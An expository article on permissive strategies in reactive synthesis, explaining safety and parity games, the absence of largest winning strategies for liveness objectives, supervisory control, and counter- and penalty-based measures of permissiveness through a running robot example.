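# Permissive strategies and strategy templates in reactive synthesis

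## Why a specification leaves many correct controllers

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a system that never stops interacting with its surroundings, such as a robot controller or a hardware circuit, from a formal statement of what the system must do. An engineer writes the requirements, and an algorithm either produces a controller that meets them whatever the surroundings do or reports that none exists. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* that synthesis is attractive because the result is correct by construction and needs no testing or verification afterwards, at least as far as the formal model matches reality.

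More than one controller usually satisfies a specification, but most synthesis tools return only one. Permissive synthesis instead computes a compact description of a large set of correct controllers, so that a person or another program can choose among them after synthesis has finished.

### A game between controller and environment

The usual method turns the problem into a game on a finite graph. Each vertex stands for a situation and each edge for a possible move. The controller picks the next edge at some vertices, and the environment picks it at the others. The environment is everything the controller does not command, such as doors, people, weather and other machines. The game treats the environment as an adversary, even if it is not actually hostile. In *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) call this adversarial assumption an abstraction for unknown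 behaviour. A controller that can beat a hostile environment can also cope with an indifferent one.

The example throughout is a small robot that moves between a dock, a hall, a laboratory and a flight of stairs, and that can fall into a pit.

| Vertex | Who moves | Possible next vertices |
|---|---|---|
| D (dock) | controller | H |
| H (hall) | controller | H, D, L, S |
| L (lab) | controller | H |
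| S (stairs) | environment | H, P |
| P (pit) | no choice | P |

A play is an infinite path through this graph, such as D, H, L, H repeated forever. Plays are infinite because a reactive system has no planned end. A strategy chooses the controller's next edge after every history, which is a finite path ending at a vertex where the controller moves. A strategy is winning from a vertex if every play that starts there and follows the strategy satisfies the specification, whatever the environment does.

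The vertices from which the controller has a winning strategy form its winning region. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) states a theorem that applies to the games considered here: from every vertex, one of the two players has a winning strategy. If the robot only has to stay out of the pit, the controller wins from D, H and L, and the environment wins from S and P. The environment wins from the stairs, S, because it chooses the move there and one of its two options is P, however unlikely the robot is to fall in practice.

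### What a specification can require

A safety requirement demands that something bad never happens, so any violation shows after finitely many steps. A liveness requirement demands that something good eventually happens, or keeps happening. No finite history violates it, since the good thing may still be on its way. Four kinds of objective cover most of the literature:

- A safety objective requires the play to stay inside a given set of vertices for ever. Example: never enter the pit.
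- A Büchi objective requires the play to visit a given set infinitely often. Example: return to the dock again and again.
- A co-Büchi objective requires the play to stay inside a given set from some point on. Example: sooner or later, stop going to the lab for good.
- A parity objective gives each vertex a number, its priority, and requires the highest number that the play meets infinitely often to be even. Example: with 2 on D, 3 on L and 1 elsewhere, return to the dock for ever but to the lab only finitely often.

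In a parity objective, higher recurring numbers override lower ones. If the dock is numbered 2 and every other vertex 1, the highest number that recurs is even exactly when the dock recurs, which is the Büchi objective from the list. If the lab is then raised to 3, a play that keeps returning to the lab loses, however often it docks, because 3 is odd and higher than 2. A play that eventually stops visiting the lab but keeps docking wins. A 4 on another vertex would override the lab's 3 in the same way.

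With enough numbers, parity objectives can express every omega-regular specification, meaning every property of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", falls within this class. A typical LTL formula says that every request eventually receives a grant. Jacobs and colleagues describe the standard translation, which turns such a formula into a deterministic automaton with a parity condition and can take doubly exponential time. The automaton's state then becomes part of each vertex, so the graph that a tool solves may be far larger than the floor plan it came from. (Some works, Jacobs and colleagues' among them, let the lowest recurring number decide. Subtracting every priority from a sufficiently large even number converts one convention into the other.)

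The robot's specification is "never P, and D again and again". On this graph the second half implies the first, because a robot that falls into the pit can't get out to dock again. The halves are still worth separating because they constrain the controller in different ways. "Never P" permanently removes the edge from H to S. Once that edge is gone, "D again and again" allows every remaining move and forbids only postponing the trip to the dock forever.

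### The one strategy that a tool returns

The controller has only one edge at D and at L, so its only choice is at H, the hall. A memoryless strategy chooses its move from the current vertex alone, which gives four strategies, one for each edge out of H. Going to S lets the environment choose P. Staying at H is safe, but the robot then waits in the hall forever. Going to L is also safe, but the robot then moves back and forth between the hall and the lab and never reaches the dock. The only memoryless strategy that wins is "at H always go to D".

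An ordinary tool would return that strategy. In a parity game, if the controller can win from a vertex, it can do so with a memoryless strategy. An algorithm can therefore limit its search to memoryless strategies, and here it would find only this one.

Incentives in the field also favour producing a single strategy. SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis tools, began in 2014. In its synthesis tracks, a tool has to output one strategy as a circuit, which is then checked by a model checker (a program that verifies a finished design against its specification). The quality ranking is based on the number of logic gates and gives no points for leaving behaviour open. A circuit as large as the reference solution earns two points, and a smaller one earns more.

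*Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) reports a general consensus that simple strategies are better because their controllers are easier to conceive and understand, and cheaper to build and maintain. Simplicity is usually measured by the number of states in a Mealy machine, a finite-state device that reads the latest move, updates its state and outputs an action. Randour questions this measure and argues that the field's shared idea of simplicity is partly a side effect of using it. Still, a small fixed controller may be enough if the requirements are final and the hardware is reliable.

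### How much the specification leaves open

The environment moves only at S, so a controller that stays off the stairs determines the whole play. The strategies that win from D, H or L are exactly those that never take the edge from H to S and take the edge from H to D infinitely often. All other choices are free, so between dockings the robot may visit the lab once or five times, or wait in the hall for an hour, and it may vary these choices from one round to the next.

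Even a small part of this freedom allows infinitely many winning strategies. Suppose the robot decides only whether to make one detour to the lab before each docking. It makes this yes-or-no choice once per round, over infinitely many rounds, and each infinite sequence of choices gives a different winning strategy. There are as many such sequences as real numbers.

Over a short horizon one can simply count. Let r(n) be the number of ways to start in the hall, make n moves without using the stairs and end in the hall. The last leg is either a one-move wait or a two-move round trip, to D or to L, which gives

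r(n) = r(n − 1) + 2·r(n − 2), with r(0) = r(1) = 1.

There are 683 such routes of ten moves. Each can still continue into a winning play, and the strategy "always go to D" follows one of them.

Correct controllers also differ in ways that a user would notice. Krishna and colleagues describe a vacuum-cleaning robot that must visit every room infinitely often, provided that every door opens infinitely often. The robot can win by parking beside a door forever so that the door cannot open. This violates the assumption about the doors, so the specification holds even though the flat stays dirty. Krishna and colleagues write that every winning strategy corresponds to a provably correct implementation, and by that standard the parked robot is as correct as one that cleans. They therefore require strategies that always leave the environment able to satisfy its assumption. The example also shows the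 risk of accepting the first winning strategy an algorithm finds.

### Who needs the unused choices

A designer needs the other correct controllers when a new requirement arrives. Suppose the robot must now collect samples, so it has to visit L infinitely often as well as D. "Always go to D" then fails, as does every other memoryless strategy, because the robot has to keep switching between the two destinations. Randour uses the same pattern to show where memory becomes necessary. One Büchi objective needs no memory, but two together can require a single bit that records which goal comes next. A designer who kept only the old controller has to solve the game again from the start, whereas one who kept the condition "take H to D infinitely often" can add "take H to L infinitely often" and directly obtain a controller that alternates.

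*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) points out that in the control of physical systems, the game graph usually describes existing equipment and stays fixed while engineers add new specifications. An earlier paper, *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz), raises the same concern about modular design, where a controller that is too restrictive may rule out behaviour that a later refinement requires.

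A controller also needs alternatives when hardware fails. If the door between hall and dock jams for a few minutes, the strategy "always go to D" prescribes only a move that the robot cannot make. The robot could still satisfy the specification by waiting or running an errand to the lab until the door opens. Bernet and colleagues give this as their first reason for preferring strategies that allow more behaviours, because the controller may be able to make another choice when an error temporarily blocks one.

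However, the freedom to choose between moves helps with a permanent fault only if the graph has another route. If the dock door never opens again, no controller wins, because the edge from H to D is the only way in. Anand and colleagues give an example in which the controller must keep reaching either of two vertices and can move directly to each. A strategy that always moves to the first fails when that edge disappears. Moving to the second still satisfies the requirement, and a controller that has recorded both options can switch without solving the game again.

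The third user is a learned policy. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward. The trained policy typically assigns a probability to each action in each state, with higher probabilities for actions that tend to earn more reward. If deliveries to the lab earn the most, the policy will choose L from the hall nearly every time and may hardly ever dock. Replacing it with "always go to D" would restore correctness but discard everything learned about rewards in training. It is better to keep the policy's preference for the lab and override it only when it chooses the stairs or puts off docking for too long.

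Researchers have combined synthesis and learning in both orders. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) first extracts a permissive strategy, then lets the learning algorithm choose among the actions it allows. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) take a trained policy and correct it while it runs. They argue that this order makes maintenance easier, because when a specification is part of training, any change to the objectives, operating conditions or rewards means recomputing the policy.

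All three users need this freedom in a form they can work with, and the literature offers several. A set-valued strategy assigns to each history a non-empty set of permitted edges rather than a single edge. Ideally it would be maximally permissive, meaning that it allows every winning strategy. For the robot, one set-valued strategy permits both D and L in the hall after a visit to the dock, but only D after a visit to the lab. It needs one bit of memory and wins whichever permitted edges the robot takes. A strategy template is a set of local conditions on the controller's edges, and it represents all the strategies that satisfy them. A template for the robot is "never take H to S, and if the robot is in the hall infinitely often, take H to D infinitely often". A shield is a runtime component that restricts or replaces another policy's actions so that the specification holds. With the lab-favoring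 policy, the shield would allow deliveries, block the stairs, and send the robot to the dock from time to time.

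## Finding every safe choice, and why progress requirements have no such answer

For the requirement "never enter the pit", a short algorithm finds one set-valued strategy that allows everything any correct controller might do. No such strategy exists for "return to the dock again and again", however much memory we allow.

### Removing the vertices that are already lost

The safety algorithm works backwards from the violation. It keeps a set W of vertices that still look safe and shrinks it step by step:

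1. Put into W every vertex that does not itself violate the requirement.
2. Look for a vertex in W from which the controller cannot guarantee staying in W for one more move. A controller vertex qualifies if all its edges leave W. An environment vertex qualifies if at least one does.
3. Remove that vertex and repeat step 2 until no vertex qualifies.
4. At each controller vertex in W, permit every edge that ends in W.

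On the robot's graph, W starts as {D, H, L, S}. The stairs (S) are removed first, because the environment moves there and can choose P. The hall (H) stays because it keeps three of its four edges, and D and L stay because both lead to H. The winning region is {D, H, L}, and the strategy forbids only the edge from H to S. One removal can lead to others. If the stairs were the only way out of the hall and the robot could not wait there, H would be removed next, followed by D and L.

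Bernet and colleagues justify the loop by showing that it removes exactly the vertices from which the environment can force a violation. The loop removes a vertex only when the environment can move from it to a vertex removed earlier, or when the controller has to. The controller can stay in W forever from any vertex that remains, because it always has an edge that stays in W and the environment never has one that leaves.

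The loop takes time proportional to the number of edges, as Anand and colleagues note. A program can reach this bound by first counting, for each controller vertex, the edges that end in W. Whenever a vertex leaves W, the program goes through its incoming edges. If an edge starts at an environment vertex, the program removes that vertex immediately; if it starts at a controller vertex, the program lowers that vertex's count and removes the vertex when the count reaches zero. After the initial count, the program handles each edge at most once. In the robot's graph, it handles only three of the nine edges, the two into P and the one into S.

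### Why nothing safe is missing

Bernet and colleagues compare strategies by the plays each one allows, counting only plays from vertices where that strategy wins. One strategy subsumes another if every play that counts for the second also counts for the first. Allowing more plays from a vertex therefore doesn't help a strategy that then fails to win from there. A largest winning strategy subsumes every other winning strategy.

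"Stay in W" is the largest winning strategy for a safety requirement. A strategy that permits an edge out of W loses, because the environment can then force a violation. Every winning strategy therefore allows only plays that remain in W, and "stay in W" allows all of them.

The strategy needs no memory either. As long as no violation has occurred, the current vertex alone determines whether the environment can force one. For example, a robot on the stairs faces the same danger whether it just came from the lab or waited in the hall all day.

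A designer can therefore describe every winning strategy with a list of edges. Anand and colleagues list the unsafe edges, those that lead from a controller vertex in the winning region to a vertex outside it. A strategy wins from every vertex in the region if and only if it never takes one of these edges. The same list can serve as a shield that blocks a learned policy's unsafe actions.

### Waiting one more time

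Now suppose that the robot must visit D infinitely often. For each number n, the rule "wait in the hall at most n times in a row, then dock" wins. A set-valued strategy that allowed everything these rules allow would have to permit a second wait in a row, because the rule for n = 2 does, and a 1001st, because the rule for n = 1001 does. It could never forbid the next wait, so the robot could follow it at every step and still wait forever.

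The problem is that a set-valued strategy restricts behaviour one move at a time, so if it allows every finite beginning of an infinite play, it allows the whole play. This is harmless for a safety requirement, because every losing play has a finite beginning that already contains the violation. But a play that waits in the hall forever violates a progress requirement even though none of its finite beginnings does.

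A winning set-valued strategy must therefore impose a deadline that the specification does not contain. Suppose that, after some history, the strategy allowed arbitrarily long continuations before the next docking. The robot has only finitely many moves at each step, so by König's lemma, a standard result on infinite trees, the strategy would also allow an infinite continuation that never docks, and it would not be winning. So after each history there must be some number b such that the robot docks within b moves. This excludes any controller that takes longer than b moves and docks regularly after that, even though such a controller is also correct.

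*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) uses such a bound to show that no finite-state controller can be maximally permissive for the requirement "raise signal g again and again". The paper finds the same obstacle when the goal has to be reached only once. In its example, the controller can move back and forth between two states, each of which has an exit to the goal. Any strategy that sets a finite limit on the number of moves between the states before the controller must leave is winning, and raising the limit makes the strategy more permissive. The limit of these strategies forbids nothing and no longer guarantees that the controller leaves.

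Combining finitely many winning strategies, however, always gives another winning strategy. After each history, the combined strategy permits every move allowed by any original strategy that could have produced that history. An infinite play has infinitely many beginnings, so at least one of the original strategies must allow infinitely many of them. That strategy also allows all the shorter beginnings, and hence the entire play, which is therefore winning. A designer can therefore enlarge any winning strategy that leaves out some correct behaviour. For the docking requirement, this process never ends, because every winning strategy is smaller than some other one.

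### Which games have a largest strategy

Bernet and colleagues prove that the robot's case is typical. If a game has a largest winning strategy, one can relabel its vertices as safe or unsafe so that the same strategy is the largest one for staying among the safe vertices. In this sense, any game with a largest winning strategy is a safety game, even if its specification is written in another form.

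The proof looks at the infinite paths inside the winning region W. If all of them satisfy the specification, the controller only has to stay in W, and the game is a safety game in all but name. Otherwise some infinite path through W loses. Call it P*, and take any winning strategy σ. For each finite beginning u of P*, construct a new strategy as follows:

- While the play still agrees with u, move along u.
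- When u ends, or when the environment leaves it, forget the past and play σ from the current vertex.

The new strategy wins because the play is still in W when the switch happens, and σ wins from there. A parity objective depends only on what occurs infinitely often, so the finite part along u does not affect who wins. A largest strategy would have to subsume the new strategy for every u. It would then allow every finite beginning of P*, and therefore P* itself. Since P* loses, no largest strategy can exist.

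In the robot example, P* can be the path on which the robot waits in the hall forever, and σ can be "always go to D". The constructed strategies are then "wait n times, then always go to D", much like the rules above.

The theorem also gives a practical test, because in a finite graph, W contains an infinite losing path exactly when it contains a cycle whose highest priority is odd. With priority 2 on the dock and 1 elsewhere, the robot's region contains two such cycles: waiting in the hall, and going to the lab and back. Without the lab or the option to wait, the only remaining cycle would pass through the dock, and "Stay in W" would be the largest winning strategy for docking again and again.

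Two ways around the theorem fail. The first is to consider only memoryless strategies. The robot has only one memoryless winning strategy, "always go to D", so it is trivially the largest, but it subsumes hardly any of the strategies with memory. The second is to relabel the vertices as safe or unsafe in a way that preserves only the winning region. This is always possible, and here it means labelling D, H and L safe and the other two vertices unsafe. But the largest strategy of the relabelled game lets the robot wait forever, which loses the original game.

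The theorem limits only what a list of permitted next moves can express, so other compact descriptions of all winning strategies are still possible. The robot's strategy template is one, because its condition on docking applies to the infinite play and not to any single move. A designer who wants a set-valued strategy has to accept one that leaves out some winning strategies. Bernet and colleagues add bounded counters to the game to obtain one that allows every play of every memoryless winning strategy.

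### The older tradition of supervisory control

Control engineers were already computing largest strategies in the 1980s, under the name supervisory control. Before that, according to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), engineers simulated factories, traffic and databases and designed the coordinating logic largely by hand, alternating trial and error with informal checks. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham wanted a theory for constructing this logic from a model and a specification.

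Their theory describes the system to be controlled, called the plant, as a generator of events. Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* gives the example of a machine that is idle, working or broken down. Its events are starting a job, finishing it, breaking down and being repaired. Some states are marked to show that the plant has completed a task, as the idle state is here.

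The engineer divides the events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. For example, a supervisor can usually prevent a machine from starting a job, but not from breaking down. After each sequence of events, the supervisor decides which controllable events to leave enabled. It never forces an event, and the plant determines which of the remaining events happens next.

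Ehlers and colleagues illustrate this with a coffee machine that may follow either of two recipes: one grinding step and two brewing steps, or two grinding steps and three brewing steps. After the first grinding step, the supervisor enables both grinding and brewing, so the machine can follow either recipe. After a second grinding step, it disables grinding. The customer's button is uncontrollable. If grinding were uncontrollable too, no supervisor would work, because nothing could stop the machine from grinding a third time.

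A supervisor that can only prevent events can often satisfy a safety specification by preventing every event it can. Wonham and colleagues explain that this trivial solution is why supervisors were required to leave the plant's behaviour as rich as possible. Reactive synthesis started from a different problem. Ehlers and colleagues point out that Church asked for any correct controller, and that a maximally permissive one does not always exist.

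The theory centers on controllable languages. A language K is a set of event sequences, and it is controllable if no uncontrollable event can carry the plant outside it. More precisely, if a sequence s begins some sequence in K, and the plant can follow s with an uncontrollable event u, then su must also begin some sequence in K. Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* reduces the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable language inside the legal one.

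This largest language always exists, because the union of any number of controllable languages is controllable. If s begins a sequence in the union, it begins a sequence in one of the languages, and that language already covers su. The union of all controllable languages within the specification is therefore the largest, and is called the supremal controllable sublanguage. If it is empty, no suitable supervisor exists.

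Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, compute it much as the safety algorithm computes W. They start from the whole legal language and apply an operator repeatedly until the result stops changing. This takes finitely many rounds if finite automata describe the languages. In the robot's case, let "climb" be the controllable move from the hall to the stairs and "fall" the uncontrollable move from there into the pit. A sequence ending in "climb" is legal so far, but the plant can extend it with "fall". The computation therefore discards the sequence, just as the safety algorithm removes S.

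Wonham and colleagues recall that an anonymous reviewer of the theory said finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The main paper appeared only in the third journal that considered it.

### Keeping the dock reachable

Supervisory control includes a requirement that looks like progress, called nonblocking, yet a largest supervisor still exists. A supervisor is nonblocking if, from every state the supervised plant can reach, some sequence of events leads to a marked state. This rules out a supervisor that prevents everything and leaves the plant stuck in the middle of a task.

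Writing the two requirements in temporal logic makes the reason clear. In Ehlers and colleagues' notation, A means "on every path", E "on some path", G "always" and F "eventually". Returning to the dock again and again is written AGF dock. Nonblocking is written AGEF dock, which requires only that at every point some path to the dock remains.

If infinitely many nonblocking supervisors are combined in the careful way described above for strategies, the result is also nonblocking. Any finite history of the combined system was possible under one of the original supervisors. That supervisor left a path from there to a marked state, and the combined supervisor leaves it too. The combination may also create infinite paths that never reach a marked state, which nonblocking allows. The same argument fails for AGF because AGF forbids such paths.

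The union argument works only if each supervisor stops contributing permissions for controllable events once the history is one it would never have produced. Ehlers and colleagues give an example in which event c₂ is forbidden and can happen only after c₁. One supervisor always prevents c₁, so it is safe even though it nominally enables c₂. Another is safe because it enables c₁ but prevents c₂. A combination that always enables whatever either of them enables would allow c₁ and then the forbidden c₂.

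In the robot example, nonblocking applies with the dock as the marked state. The pit has no path to the dock, and the stairs can lead to the pit, so the supervisor has to prevent the move from H to S. It can permit everything else, including waiting again, since the robot can still dock afterwards. The largest nonblocking supervisor is therefore the same as the strategy found for "never enter the pit".

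In general, the computation has to alternate between two checks. One removes states from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state, and the other removes states that can no longer reach a marked one. Removing states in either check may require further removals in the other. Suppose the only way into the dock were at the top of the stairs, where the environment chose between D and P. The first check would remove the stairs, since the robot might fall. The hall would still have permitted moves, waiting and going to the lab, but the robot could never dock again, so a second reachability check would have to remove H and L too. A simplified algorithm in an appendix to Ehlers and colleagues' paper computes reachability only at the beginning, and on this graph it would return a supervisor that blocks. The standard algorithm in their main text repeats both checks.

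For a plant with n states and a specification automaton with k states, the standard algorithm takes time proportional to n²k² in the worst case, or nk if every cycle of the plant passes through a marked state. These figures can be misleading because n grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten machines with five states each give a plant of nearly ten million states. Finding the most permissive supervisor is still much easier than finding one with the fewest states. *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that dynamic programming easily solves the basic problem when the supervisor sees every event, but that minimising the number of supervisor states is intractable.

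### How much progress nonblocking gives

Nonblocking is weaker than a liveness guarantee in two ways. It lets the controller postpone the goal forever, as the waiting robot does, and it can hold even when reaching the goal depends on the environment. Suppose the environment controls the door to the dock, and a robot that finds it shut returns to the hall. The dock remains reachable, so the nonblocking requirement holds, but no controller can guarantee even one docking because the door may be shut on every attempt.

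Whether this matters depends on what chooses among the enabled events. If a finite plant keeps running and picks each enabled event with some fixed positive probability, a goal that stays reachable recurs infinitely often with probability one, so nonblocking is enough in practice. The goal is not guaranteed to recur if a learned policy chooses the lab whenever it can, or if the environment is hostile.

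Ehlers and colleagues make the relation between the two fields exact by translating supervisory control into a game. They first build the safety specification into the plant, so the supervisor only has to enforce nonblocking. Each plant state x becomes a vertex where the controller selects one controllable event possible at x, or none. The environment then executes the selected event or any uncontrollable event possible at x. A set-valued strategy that permits several selections corresponds to a supervisor that enables several events, and the largest strategy for AGEF corresponds to the largest supervisor. For a plant with n states and e controllable events, the game has at most n(e + 2) vertices.

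The translation does not extend to all specifications. Ehlers and colleagues also pose the wider problem of deciding whether a maximally permissive strategy exists for any given formula of the branching-time logic CTL*, and computing it if so, but they did not know how to solve this in general. *Compositional Supervisory Control via Reactive Synthesis and Automated Planning*, by Ciolek, Braberman and colleagues, uses the connection but gives up maximal permissiveness. It translates supervisory control problems for reactive synthesis and planning tools, which then search for correct supervisors. The translations keep the plant's components separate, which avoids a possible exponential growth in size.

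Even a pure safety requirement may have no largest strategy if the supervisor cannot observe every event. Suppose the robot can load a sample or enter a washing bay but must never enter the bay loaded, and the supervisor cannot observe loading. One safe supervisor permits loading and keeps the bay closed, while another keeps the bay open and prevents loading. A supervisor that allowed everything these two allow would have to permit both moves at the start. It could not close the bay in response to a loading it did not observe, so the robot could enter the bay loaded.

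Wonham and colleagues trace the failure to the loss of the union property that made the original theory work. A supervisor with limited observation may be able to enforce each of two languages but not their union. Researchers have restored a largest solution by imposing stricter conditions. The earliest, called normality, in effect allows a supervisor to prevent only events that it can observe. It sometimes leaves no behaviour at all, even though a supervisor exists under a less strict condition. A later condition, relative observability, drops that restriction and generally permits more behaviour.

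## Choosing a measure of freedom when no largest strategy exists

Every winning set-valued strategy for "return to the dock again and again" leaves out some correct behaviour, so a designer has to decide which behaviour to give up. The designer can choose a class of strategies that matter and compute a set-valued strategy that contains them all, or assign a penalty to each blocked edge and look for the strategy with the lowest penalty. To keep all correct behaviour, the designer has to replace the set-valued strategy with a description that can represent every winning strategy.

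### Counting visits away from the dock

Bernet and colleagues call a strategy permissive if it allows every play that any memoryless winning strategy allows. Their method relies on the fact that, under a memoryless winning strategy, a play can make at most n_p visits to vertices of odd priority p before it meets a higher priority, where n_p is the number of vertices of priority p in the graph. With more visits, the play would reach one of these vertices twice with no higher priority in between. The strategy permits the same moves on every visit, so the play could repeat this loop forever, and the player would lose because p is odd.

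The construction adds counters that enforce this limit. Bernet and colleagues let the lowest recurring priority decide the winner, so the rules below are a translation into the convention where the highest decides:

- Each odd priority p has a counter that runs from 0 to n_p.
- When the play leaves a vertex of even priority, the counters for all lower priorities return to 0.
- When the play leaves a vertex of odd priority p, the counter for p goes up by one and the counters for lower priorities return to 0.
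- If the counter for p is already full, it returns to 0 and the counter for the next higher odd priority goes up instead, like carrying a digit in addition. The controller loses if no higher counter has room.

Avoiding an overflow is a safety requirement, so the safety algorithm finds the largest strategy that avoids one. Every play this strategy allows is winning, because if an odd priority p were the highest to recur infinitely often, the counters for p and above would eventually stop resetting, and repeated visits to p would make them overflow.

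The dock D has priority 2, and the hall H and lab L have priority 1. There is one counter, which runs from 0 to 2, so the robot may make at most two consecutive visits outside the dock. When it arrives in the hall from the dock, it may return immediately or wait once and then return. It may not go to the lab, because it would have to come back through the hall, which would be a third visit outside the dock.

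This limit depends on the size of the graph, not on what the designer wants. If the stairs and the pit stay in the graph with priority 1, the limit rises to four and the same construction permits a trip to the lab, although the robot can do nothing new. The argument that every allowed play wins works for any limit, so a designer can choose a larger one. With a limit of three, the robot can visit the lab once before each docking.

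Bernet and colleagues also mention a stronger version, which contains every winning strategy with a fixed number of memory states. The repetition argument applies to pairs of a vertex and a memory state, so for k memory states a limit of k·n_p is enough. In the robot example, two memory states give a limit of four, and the strategy includes the controller that alternates between dock and lab.

Raising the limit matters more when a vertex has a high odd priority. Suppose the lab has priority 3, so the robot must eventually stop visiting it. The lab's counter never resets because no vertex has a priority above 3. With the standard limits, the robot may visit the lab only once and must afterwards always go straight from the hall to the dock, although the specification allows any finite number of lab visits.

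The safety game has one copy of each vertex for every combination of counter values, so its size is exponential in the number of priorities. The algorithm avoids building this game. Because a lower counter value is never worse for the controller, it only needs to store, for each vertex, the highest value from which the controller can still avoid an overflow. With the limit of two, these values are 2 for the dock, 1 for the hall and 0 for the lab. A move is permitted if the updated counter is no higher than the value stored at the next vertex. A robot that leaves the hall with counter 0 raises it to 1, which is low enough for the dock and the hall but too high for the lab.

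The algorithm finds these values by starting with the maximum everywhere and lowering one value at a time until nothing changes. For n vertices and d priorities, it takes O(n^(d/2+1)) time and O(nd log n) space. When Bernet and colleagues published the method, these bounds matched the best ones known for only deciding who wins a parity game. The algorithm is the same as one that Marcin Jurdziński had published in 2000 for deciding the winner.

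### When every winning strategy needs memory

A winning strategy is permissive if it contains all memoryless winning strategies. If there are none, every winning strategy is permissive, however little it allows. This happens when the robot has to collect samples and must visit both D and L again and again.

In *Down the Borel Hierarchy*, Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann replace the definition with one that still works for Muller games, in which the set of vertices visited infinitely often determines the winner. For the sample-collecting robot, the only winning set is {D, H, L}, while {H}, {D, H} and {H, L} are losing.

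Each losing set's score is the number of times the play has visited all of the set's vertices since it last visited a vertex outside the set. If the play settles into a losing set, that set's score grows without bound. Earlier work showed that a player who can win a Muller game can also keep all the opponent's scores at two or below. Neider and colleagues therefore build a safety game in which the controller loses once any losing set's score reaches three. The largest strategy for that game contains every strategy that keeps the scores at two or below.

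The result sets simple limits for the robot, which may wait at most once in a row, dock at most twice between lab visits, and visit the lab at most twice between dockings. However, the safety game can be very large. Its size is bounded by (n!)³ vertices when the original game has n vertices, which is 216 for the robot's three but about 5 × 10¹⁹ for ten.

Neider and colleagues then generalise the idea. A designer can choose any set of finite histories that a finite automaton recognises, provided it meets two conditions. Every play whose beginnings all belong to the set must be winning, and the controller must be able to stay within the set from every vertex where it can win. The safety algorithm then finds the largest strategy that stays within the set. The designer can therefore choose the deadline explicitly. In a system that must answer requests, for example, the designer can ask for the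 most general strategy that answers each one within a fixed number of steps, as long as the controller can meet that bound.

### Putting a price on blocked edges

Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, compare strategies by a number. Each of the controller's edges has a weight, which the strategy pays as a penalty whenever the play reaches the edge's starting vertex and the strategy blocks the edge. If cᵢ is the total weight blocked at step i, the penalty of a winning play is the long-run average

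lim sup (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁) / n.

A losing play has an infinite penalty, and a strategy is as bad as the worst play it allows.

Let the edge from the hall to the stairs have weight 0, since every winning strategy has to block it, and let the other edges out of the hall have weight 1. "Always go to D" blocks two of these weight-1 edges on every hall visit, and the robot is in the hall every other step, so the average penalty is 1. The counter strategy with a limit of two has the same penalty, even though it allows strictly more. In its worst play, the robot repeatedly waits and then docks. The strategy blocks one weight-1 edge on the first hall visit, two on the second and none at the dock, which also averages 1.

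Longer deadlines lower the penalty. Suppose a strategy blocks only the stairs during the first k visits outside the dock and then makes the robot dock as soon as it is next in the hall. In the worst play it blocks two edges once every k + 2 steps, so its penalty is 2/(k + 2), which is 0.2 for k = 8 and 0.02 for k = 98. No fixed k gives a penalty of 0, but a strategy that increases k after every docking reaches 0 and still makes the robot dock infinitely often. Bouyer and colleagues give a similar example to show that an optimal strategy may need infinite memory.

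An optimal strategy provably always exists. This is consistent with the theorem that there is no largest strategy, because many strategies can share the lowest penalty without any of them containing the rest. One robot strategy may add one to k after each docking and another may double it, and both have penalty 0. A strategy that enforces "always go to D" for the first million steps and relaxes only afterwards also has penalty 0, because no finite beginning affects a long-run average. The penalty alone is therefore not enough for a designer who cares about the robot's freedom in its first week.

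To compute the lowest penalty, Bouyer and colleagues translate the problem into a mean-payoff parity game, in which the controller must satisfy a parity objective and maximise an average payoff. At each of its vertices, the controller chooses a set of edges to permit and incurs a penalty for blocking the rest. The opponent then picks which permitted edge the play follows, which accounts for the worst choice a user of the set-valued strategy could make.

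At a vertex with k edges, the controller chooses among 2^k − 1 non-empty sets of edges, so the direct translation can be exponentially large. A smaller translation goes through the edges one at a time. The controller blocks or allows each edge, and the opponent may select an allowed edge in place of any earlier selection. After the last edge, the play follows the opponent's latest selection.

The smaller version shows that the question "is there a strategy with penalty at most x?" is in both NP and coNP, so yes and no answers both have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Deciding the winner of a parity game is also in both classes, so by this standard the measure adds little difficulty. The algorithm takes O(n^(d+3)·m·W) time for n vertices, m edges, d priorities and a largest weight W, but it returns only the lowest penalty. Finite-memory strategies can come arbitrarily close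 to that value, but Bouyer and colleagues left computing them to future work.

### Penalties when chance is involved

Real robots also slip, misread sensors and lose messages. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, add such uncertainty to the game. After a player chooses an action, a known probability distribution determines the next state. The specification bounds either the probability of reaching a target or an expected total, such as the number of moves or the energy used.

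A multi-strategy is a set-valued strategy, and here it uses no memory. It is sound if every controller that keeps to its permitted actions meets the bound against every environment. In one example, a robot has to cross an area of four locations in at most five moves on average, while a second robot may get in its way. The fastest plan takes 3.5 moves on average. A sound multi-strategy can also allow a slower route, since that route takes exactly five, and it has to block only one action in the model.

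Dräger and colleagues offer two ways to add up the penalties. A static penalty adds the weights of all blocked actions over all states, including those the robot never visits. A dynamic penalty is the expected total along a run, in the worst case over the environment and the permitted choices. An action blocked in a corridor the robot often uses therefore counts for more than one blocked in a corner it rarely reaches. The weights are useful only for comparing multi-strategies, and Dräger and colleagues warn that the totals need not mean anything on their own.

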